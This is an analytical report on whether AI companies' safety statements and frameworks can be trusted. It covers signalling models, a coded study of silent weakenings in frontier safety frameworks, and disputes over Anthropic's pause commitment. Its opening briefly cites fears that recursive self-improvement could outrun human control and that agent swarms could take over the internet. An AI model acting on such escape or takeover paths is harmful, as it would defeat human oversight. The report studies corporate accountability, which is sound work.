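In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that this process would outrun people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would allow researchers to make it much safer.

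His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

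Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on rivals or governments, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he expects a slowdown to cost Anthropic nothing, he can recommend it without choosing between safety and money.

Anthropic acted on its promise in October, when it began giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. Karpf had objected in September that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, are effective because the law puts them there, and that poorly paid evaluators might hope for a job at Anthropic. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most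 of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced more steps. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

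Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, since Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI progress accelerated.

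These steps have business uses too. Anthropic said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and better security protects its trained models, which are among its most valuable property. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the stock market debut. That timing is open to suspicion, but legal limits on publicity around a share sale could also explain it.

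The 14 days are harder to defend because Amodei proposed in the same essay that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, though it has removed an earlier pause commitment from its safety framework.

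Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act. That record is compatible with Amodei fully believing his warnings. He may think that the world needs a 60-day wait but that a company acting alone can manage only 14 days.

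## The case that sincerity is the wrong question

Even if Amodei believes his warnings, a regulator who wants to rely on Anthropic's 14-day wait has to ask what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. Some writers start from that question and argue that, regardless of what the speaker believes, a statement's value to outsiders depends on what the speaker stands to gain and who can check the statement.

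Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to this view after serving on OpenAI's board. In 2024 they wrote in *The Economist* that if any company could have governed itself while safely building advanced AI, it would have been OpenAI. They concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

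Beneficence signalling covers all the ways AI developers can show that their work is likely to benefit society, from ethical principles to independent audits. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued more generally that a set of principles can honestly express its writers' views and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do. Outsiders also cannot tell an honest writer from one who writes what customers and regulators want to read, because they cannot observe intentions. Rosenstock suggested looking instead for signals that are hard to send without behaving well.

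### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, even if it is false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can carry information even when the speaker has something to gain, and that it carries more when the speaker and the listener want similar things.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The company sends the regulator a message, and the regulator then decides how strict to be. The regulator wants the strictness to equal the danger, while the company wants it to equal the danger plus some amount b, called the bias, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets.

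If b is 0.05, the company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed its reports, the company would be tempted to add 0.05 to each one. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the company would add more. But the company can credibly say which of a few broad ranges the danger falls in, and the regulator will respond to the middle of that range. To exaggerate, the company would then have to claim the next range up, which would usually make the regulator stricter than even the company wants.

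This works only if a company whose model sits exactly on the boundary between two ranges is indifferent between them. The strictness it wants must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives the consequence, which is that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

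Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since w has to be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. With b = 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so at most three distinct messages are possible. The three ranges have widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cut-points near 0.13 and 0.47.

The table shows how quickly communication breaks down as the bias grows. The last column gives the average reduction in the regulator's uncertainty, measured by the variance of its estimate.

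| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Cut-points | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

When the bias b is 0.25 or more, there is no room for a second range, so the company's message conveys nothing. At any bias, the regulator may also ignore every message, which leaves the company no reason to make its messages informative. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it means distrust can stop communication even between parties who want nearly the same thing.

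A company with a positive bias wants outsiders to react more strongly than they would if they knew the truth, perhaps to advertise its model's power or to burden its rivals with costly rules. A company that wants to be left alone has a negative bias, which mirrors the cut-points. With a bias of −0.05 they are near 0.53 and 0.87, so the company's most alarming message places the danger in the top 13% of the scale. With a bias of +0.05, the most alarming message places it only in the top 53%. Warnings are therefore more informative when they come from a company that would rather reassure people.

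A sincere person can have a large bias, because the bias b in Crawford and Sobel's model measures only disagreement about how outsiders should respond. An executive who sincerely wants stricter rules than a fully informed public would choose could have the same b as a cynic who wants to hurt competitors, and in the model their warnings would then be equally informative.

This conclusion assumes that the honest executive would also shade the truth for a good cause, so the model does not fit someone who hates lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to evidence that a speaker can withhold but not fake. Executives probably fall somewhere in between.

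The assumption that the regulator knows b is also unrealistic. The alleged motives for safety talk would bias a company's statements in different directions, so outsiders may not even know whether b is positive or negative.

Companies also speak to several audiences at once. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the same model to this case. Suppose a company wants investors to rate its AI model 0.25 more powerful than it is and lawmakers to treat it as 0.25 less powerful. It could convey nothing to either group in private. But if it cares equally about both and must make one public statement, its biases cancel out and it can do no better than tell the truth. This is a reason to trust a prospectus more than a private briefing, provided both audiences read the prospectus.

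### What an act adds to a warning

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how actions can be convincing when words are not. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but productive people may find it easier to get a degree. If getting one is so hard for everyone else that the higher wage isn't worth the effort, only productive people will do it. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of productivity, even if the course taught nothing useful. The signal works because the degree is harder for less productive people to get. Likewise, an expensive act is not evidence of sincerity if a cynic would perform it just as readily.

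Imagine 100 sincere AI companies and 100 strategic ones, which say and do whatever pays. Suppose 90% of the sincere companies would warn about AI, and so would 60% of the strategic ones, because warnings are good advertising. Then 90 of the 150 companies that issue warnings are sincere, so hearing a warning from a randomly chosen company should raise an outsider's belief that it is sincere from 50% to 60%.

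Now suppose 30% of sincere companies would give up a lucrative contract on principle, but only 5% of strategic ones would. With 100 companies of each kind, 35 would give up the contract, and 30 of those would be sincere, so seeing a company do this should raise the belief that it is sincere to about 86%. The sacrifice is strong evidence even though most sincere companies would not make it, because strategic companies would make it so rarely. People who disagree about what Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms proves are often disagreeing about how likely a strategic company would be to make such a sacrifice.

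The figure can also change. Rosenstock applies Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. If customers reward companies for making principled sacrifices, strategic companies will make more of them. If 20% of strategic companies made such a sacrifice, it would be no better evidence of sincerity than a warning.

Knowing that a company is sincere may not tell an outsider much about whether it will keep a promise. Suppose that under heavy competition, sincere companies would keep a promise 50% of the time and strategic ones 30%. An outsider who went from 50% to 86% confident that a company was sincere would raise their estimate that it will keep the promise only from 40% to 47%. A penalty that made 90% of both kinds comply would raise the estimate to 90%, and nobody would have to work out which kind a company was.

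### Costly signals and the OpenAI board

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This definition is different from Spence's, because the cost can come from breaking a promise rather than from making it. They described four mechanisms:

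- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test AI models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs** fall due in the future, as with a commitment to keep letting others verify how an AI system works.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

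A sunk cost can show what a company cared about when it spent the money, but it doesn't stop the company from changing its mind. Tied hands and instalment costs can make even a cynical company keep a promise, as long as somebody notices a breach and penalizes it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that some signals are unintentional and that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

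One of the brief's examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Imbrie and colleagues wrote that the delay showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have caused. They were less impressed by the detailed safety report that OpenAI published with its GPT-4 model, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed the report.

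The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up. But it stopped holding back after a competitor moved, so anyone who had relied on it to keep Claude off the market would have been disappointed.

Altman reprimanded Toner for the brief in an email, saying it put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that he reportedly argued the brief was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic.

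Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Hetzner, Toner said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. A source told *The New Yorker* that the directors compared notes and found that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the discussions as a normal boardroom debate. The board fired him in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

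Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, and that the dispute over the brief was only one more example of why they could not trust him. She said he had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If she is right, even the board, which had legal authority over the company, could not tell how well those processes worked, and outsiders who had only its published statements would have been less able to tell.

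### When a true warning speeds up a rival

Even when every warning is true, incentives can also distort what outsiders hear. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studied an AI company that can hide evidence of a danger but cannot fake it. A warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to rivals that the company's research is going well, since advanced projects are more likely to uncover dangerous abilities.

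The model has two strategic players, Lab A and its rival, Lab B. Events happen in this order:

1. Lab A privately learns whether it has proof of a danger, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to prepare a public report.
2. If it has proof, it either publishes a warning or stays silent. The warning proves the danger without directly revealing how advanced the lab is.
3. If there is a warning, defenders take precautions, such as fixing vulnerable software.
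4. Lab B sees whether there was a warning and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with proof of a danger are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it. Once Lab B knows the danger is real, it benefits from accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that Lab A is advanced. A warning is worth 4 units to Lab A, but preparing the report reduces its payoff by 0 to 12 units. If Lab B accelerates, an advanced Lab A loses 3 units because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses only 1.

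If Lab B never accelerated after warnings, advanced and less advanced labs would be equally willing to issue them. Lab B would then think a warning was 70% likely to come from an advanced lab, and would want to accelerate. But if Lab B always accelerated, so many advanced labs would stay silent that this probability would fall to about 44%, and Lab B would no longer gain by accelerating. In equilibrium, where neither lab can gain by changing its strategy, Lab B accelerates after about 61% of warnings, and enough advanced labs stay silent that a warning has exactly a 60% chance of coming from one.

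Advanced labs that have proof of a danger publish it less often than other labs with such proof (18% compared with 28%). Most dangers go unreported, so silence is poor evidence that a model is safe. Ding notes that a lab that cares only about avoiding an accident may still publish a warning, even if this makes a rival faster, because the warning prompts defenders to act.

Rewarding labs more for warnings can raise the risk of an accident. If the value of a warning rises from 4 to 7 units, a third of advanced labs and half of the others report the dangers they find, but Lab B then accelerates after every warning. Compared with no warnings, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at a value of 4 but raise it by 0.077 points at 7. Adding a confidential way to tell defenders works much better. With the value still at 4, Lab B would accelerate after only 8% of public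 warnings, and the reduction in accident risk would grow to 0.159 points.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on Lab B being able to catch up. If it could not, evidence of Lab A's progress would discourage it from trying. The example is also simpler than real announcements. Anthropic published capability results along with its warning about Mythos, so rivals did not have to rely on the warning alone. Ding says public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

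### Decoupling and structural secrecy

So far, this report has treated each company as a single person with one set of aims. Sociologists have explained how an organization's words and actions can differ without anyone planning it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt formal rules partly because outsiders expect them to, while their members do the actual work differently, a pattern they called decoupling. Nils Brunsson later described a similar pattern, organized hypocrisy, in which an organization satisfies one group with talk and another with action.

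Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Specialists each knew their own part of the work, but nobody could see how the small departures from the rules added up. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. An organization with this problem misleads outsiders partly because its own leaders don't know what is going on.

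*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) sets out what decoupling and structural secrecy each predict about the summary of changes a company publishes when it revises its safety framework. Suppose the new version creates a risk committee but requires less frequent testing. If the company is decoupling, the summary should mention the committee and omit the change to testing. Under structural secrecy, the people writing the summary would miss changes they didn't have in mind, but they should be as likely to miss a stricter rule as a looser one. Zhu found that companies omit weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, which fits decoupling better.

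This pattern still doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu points out that the people who write the summaries may be enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on. Interviews with staff would help distinguish between the theories, because if structural secrecy is the explanation, senior managers should be surprised to learn what had changed.

### When nobody can check

Sincerity still matters for decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as which dangers to test for and whether to stop training a model after a strange result. AI companies make many such decisions, and no contract can list them all in advance. Suppose sincere companies would make the careful choice in these cases 90% of the time and strategic ones only 10%. Raising an outsider's belief that a company is sincere from 50% to 86% would then raise the outsider's estimate of the chance of a careful choice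 from 50% to 79%, a much larger gain than in the earlier example.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that motives other than profit generally push companies towards responsible behaviour. They did not find it plausible that companies care only about profit, but mostly assumed it in order to study a "worst case scenario". They also warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A regulator can reasonably plan for cynical companies without assuming that every company is cynical.

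Askell and colleagues pointed out that careful development takes time and money, and that customers will not pay extra for safety they cannot assess. Even if every company would prefer to be careful, each may cut corners because it expects its competitors to do so. In that situation, giving executives a way to check on one another would help more than making them more sincere.

Sincerity may matter most when a company decides whether to let outsiders in. Companies with nothing to hide have less to lose from this than others do, so offering access can be a signal, in Spence's sense, that a company has nothing to hide. Access can also make the company more reliable later, if the outsiders keep it when their findings become embarrassing. Otherwise, the arrangement depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge, and a new chief executive could end it.

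## Do safety commitments weaken, and do companies say so?

A company can avoid breaking an inconvenient safety promise by publishing a new version of its safety framework with a weaker promise that it can keep. An outsider who reads only the latest version will not notice the change, and an auditor who checks the company against that version will find nothing wrong.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The log shows that companies make unannounced changes, but not what share of all changes these make up. In September 2026, Zhu tried to measure that share by comparing 710 commitments across twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks.

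### Turning documents into numbers

Zhu first collected every public version of the frameworks that twelve companies published after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Companies sometimes replace a file without renaming it. In March 2025, for example, Meta edited version 1.1 of its framework to exclude models that merely match the most capable ones, without changing the version number. Counting such replacements, Zhu found 43 files. Only seven companies had published at least two labelled versions, so the other five had no revisions to study.

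Zhu also collected each company's own account of each revision, which could be a changelog, an announcement, or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked).

Zhu counts commitments, which range in strength from "we must" to "we may". A plain description of a practice, such as "we test every model", counts as a full-strength commitment because readers of a policy will expect the practice to continue. General descriptions of AI's dangers are not counted.

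For each pair of consecutive versions, the coder looks in the new version for each commitment from the old one. The company may have kept, strengthened, weakened, or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. The coder then searches the new version for commitments that the old one lacked.

A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength is not material. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because such a list defines what the rule covers, but not if it begins with "for example".

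Finally, the coder asks whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. There are three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog said that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog said it was "adjusting the update cadence", but not in which direction.
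- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. The next version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If A, P and S are the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, there are two versions of the rate:

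strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes: 140 were announced, 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 64% (252/392). The lenient rate, which includes only the silent ones, is 30% (118/392).

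A careful reader can still use a vague account to work out where to look, which is a reason to prefer the lenient rate. But a vague account can also mislead readers. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, set a danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. It later deleted the 2x figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. If Zhu counts sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

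### Would another coder agree?

These percentages mean little if a second coder with the same codebook would have sorted the changes differently. The simplest check is how often two coders agree, but they will agree often by luck if nearly everything belongs in one category. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement one would expect if the coders had handed out the same labels at random, Dₑ:

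α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label many changes "silent" or "announced" and disagree about 10% of them. If each coder uses the two labels equally often, random labelling would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each coder calls 90% of the changes silent, random labelling would produce only 18% disagreement, and alpha falls to 0.44, below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

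Anthropic's model Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then had it repeat the coding three times. The repeats agreed closely, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.94 on which changes were material and 0.86 on whether companies had announced them. This mainly shows that the same model applies the codebook consistently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their codes matched Zhu's well on materiality, but agreement was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent.

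Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. The effect was small, since the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputes, although those rulings mostly went against the hypothesis by moving changes out of the silent category. The model coders all came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Anthropic's scores are neither especially good nor especially bad, but without independent human coders nobody knows whether they are accurate.

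### What changed and what companies mentioned

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%). Only eight were relocated. Under the codebook, a commitment counts as weakened even if the company loosened it in one respect and tightened it in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the figure to 70%.

The table shows how much the revisions differed. The third column covers only commitments that were already in the older version.

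| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
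| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 65% | No account | No account |

In nine of the twelve revisions, most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and one of xAI's, which changed only four existing commitments.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision, so it does not mean that frameworks became weaker overall. With these included, companies added or strengthened about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. These totals give every commitment equal weight, whether it is a promise to stop training a dangerous model or to hold a meeting.

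Under the strict definition, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings went unannounced more often in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, though some of those revisions contain only two or four strengthenings. Under the lenient definition, the rates are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to direct readers to a weakened commitment as to a strengthened one, but less likely to say which way a weakened one had changed. The evidence for decoupling is thus weaker than it appears from the strict figures alone.

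Longer explanations were not much more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but left two-thirds of the material changes unannounced under the strict definition. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

A redline partly solves the problem because it shows every edit, and Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions. The company described its updates in version 3.1 as minor clarifications, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened commitments. The redline marked all five. Without it, two would have counted as silent under the strict definition. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter, and Anthropic did not publish one for version 3.0, its biggest rewrite.

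Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions before that date and 67% across the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made things worse, but they provide no evidence that it made companies more forthcoming.

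Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can comply by justifying a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a changelog describing how and why a framework changed, but a company can also meet that requirement with a vague description. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments.

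Nobody has made the same measurements for banks' or drug companies' policies, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual. The rate also cannot show why a company left something out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's revision is the most disputed. The company's first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pausing development of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required, regardless of what other companies did.

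Version 2.0, in October 2024, was softer. If a model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not introduce them immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. In its changelog, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could defend that statement by pointing out that the temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the permanent ones.

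A narrower promise to pause training remained until version 3.0 removed it on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the new version the policy's most significant update so far. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

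Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay will last until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. The policy contains no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a delay would cost Anthropic the most. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

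In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

1. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation.
3. One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to introduce alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

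The ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Anthropic could have continued to treat unclear cases as dangerous, as it said it had been doing. Competition does explain the change, and Anthropic stated that motive itself. If one developer paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

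Zhu therefore codes the end of the pause as announced. Anthropic was less open about smaller changes. It dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, without mentioning either change in its account. The compliance document has a changelog, but outsiders cannot check the changelog because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the document.

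Anthropic also added commitments. It now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also has to publish a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself, though it calls these "public goals" and not "hard commitments".

People disagree about what Anthropic had promised, and therefore about whether it broke a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, argued that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees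 had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in exactly this way. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered its commitments broken.

Karnofsky and the commenter could both be right. The policy may have allowed for changes while employees sincerely described it as permanent. In that case, anyone who relied on the employees would have avoided the mistake by reading the policy closely.

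### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, announced on 15 April 2025, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. The framework's reasoning is that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. For example, if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm.

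OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards only if it met three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would still allow a large drop in standards. If every careful company had such a clause, one reckless release would allow all of them to lower their standards to just above the reckless company's. The first condition is a stronger protection, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met.

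OpenAI disclosed this clause in the changelog and in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also explained that the framework would no longer cover the risk of AI being used for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new version for its clearer risk categories. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given extra training.

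According to a footnote, if a model has not crossed OpenAI's "High" danger threshold, fine-tuned versions of it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. This may be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but the changelog does not include it, so Adler's word "quietly" is accurate.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models when deciding whether to release it. So in all three companies' frameworks, some of the protection outsiders can expect now depends on the behaviour of firms that the framework does not bind.

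### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI has published no account of any of its revisions. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, included sample limits for tests of dangerous knowledge. One was a score of 15% on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best AI models already scored 35.4%. xAI marked the numbers as examples and said it would choose the real ones later.

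The August version dropped those limits and described its procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). In the draft, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give vetted experts and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but now said only that it "may notify" them. Zhu counted 17 commitments weakened in this revision, 10 strengthened and 7 added.

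The August version did set a numerical condition, allowing xAI to release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK had almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. In June 2026, xAI replaced the condition with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable.

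xAI may have agreed with its critics and abandoned a bad measure, or it may have wanted more freedom to release models. The text is compatible with either. xAI (2026) tells readers to "expect significant changes" as its models become more capable, but gives them no way to learn the reasons. California's law was in force by then. It does not define "material modification", so it is not certain that xAI owed the public a justification.

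However, xAI does not seem to stay silent specifically to hide bad news. It also did not announce its December 2025 revision, which strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened only one. A company that cared mainly about appearances would probably have publicized those improvements.

### How much the frameworks promise

A weakened commitment may still be stronger than any competitor's. Looking only at changes penalizes companies that started with ambitious promises, because a company that never promised to pause cannot withdraw that promise. How much the frameworks contain therefore matters too.

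In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, decide what is acceptable, reduce risks, and assign responsibility. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm language scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The overall score was a weighted average.

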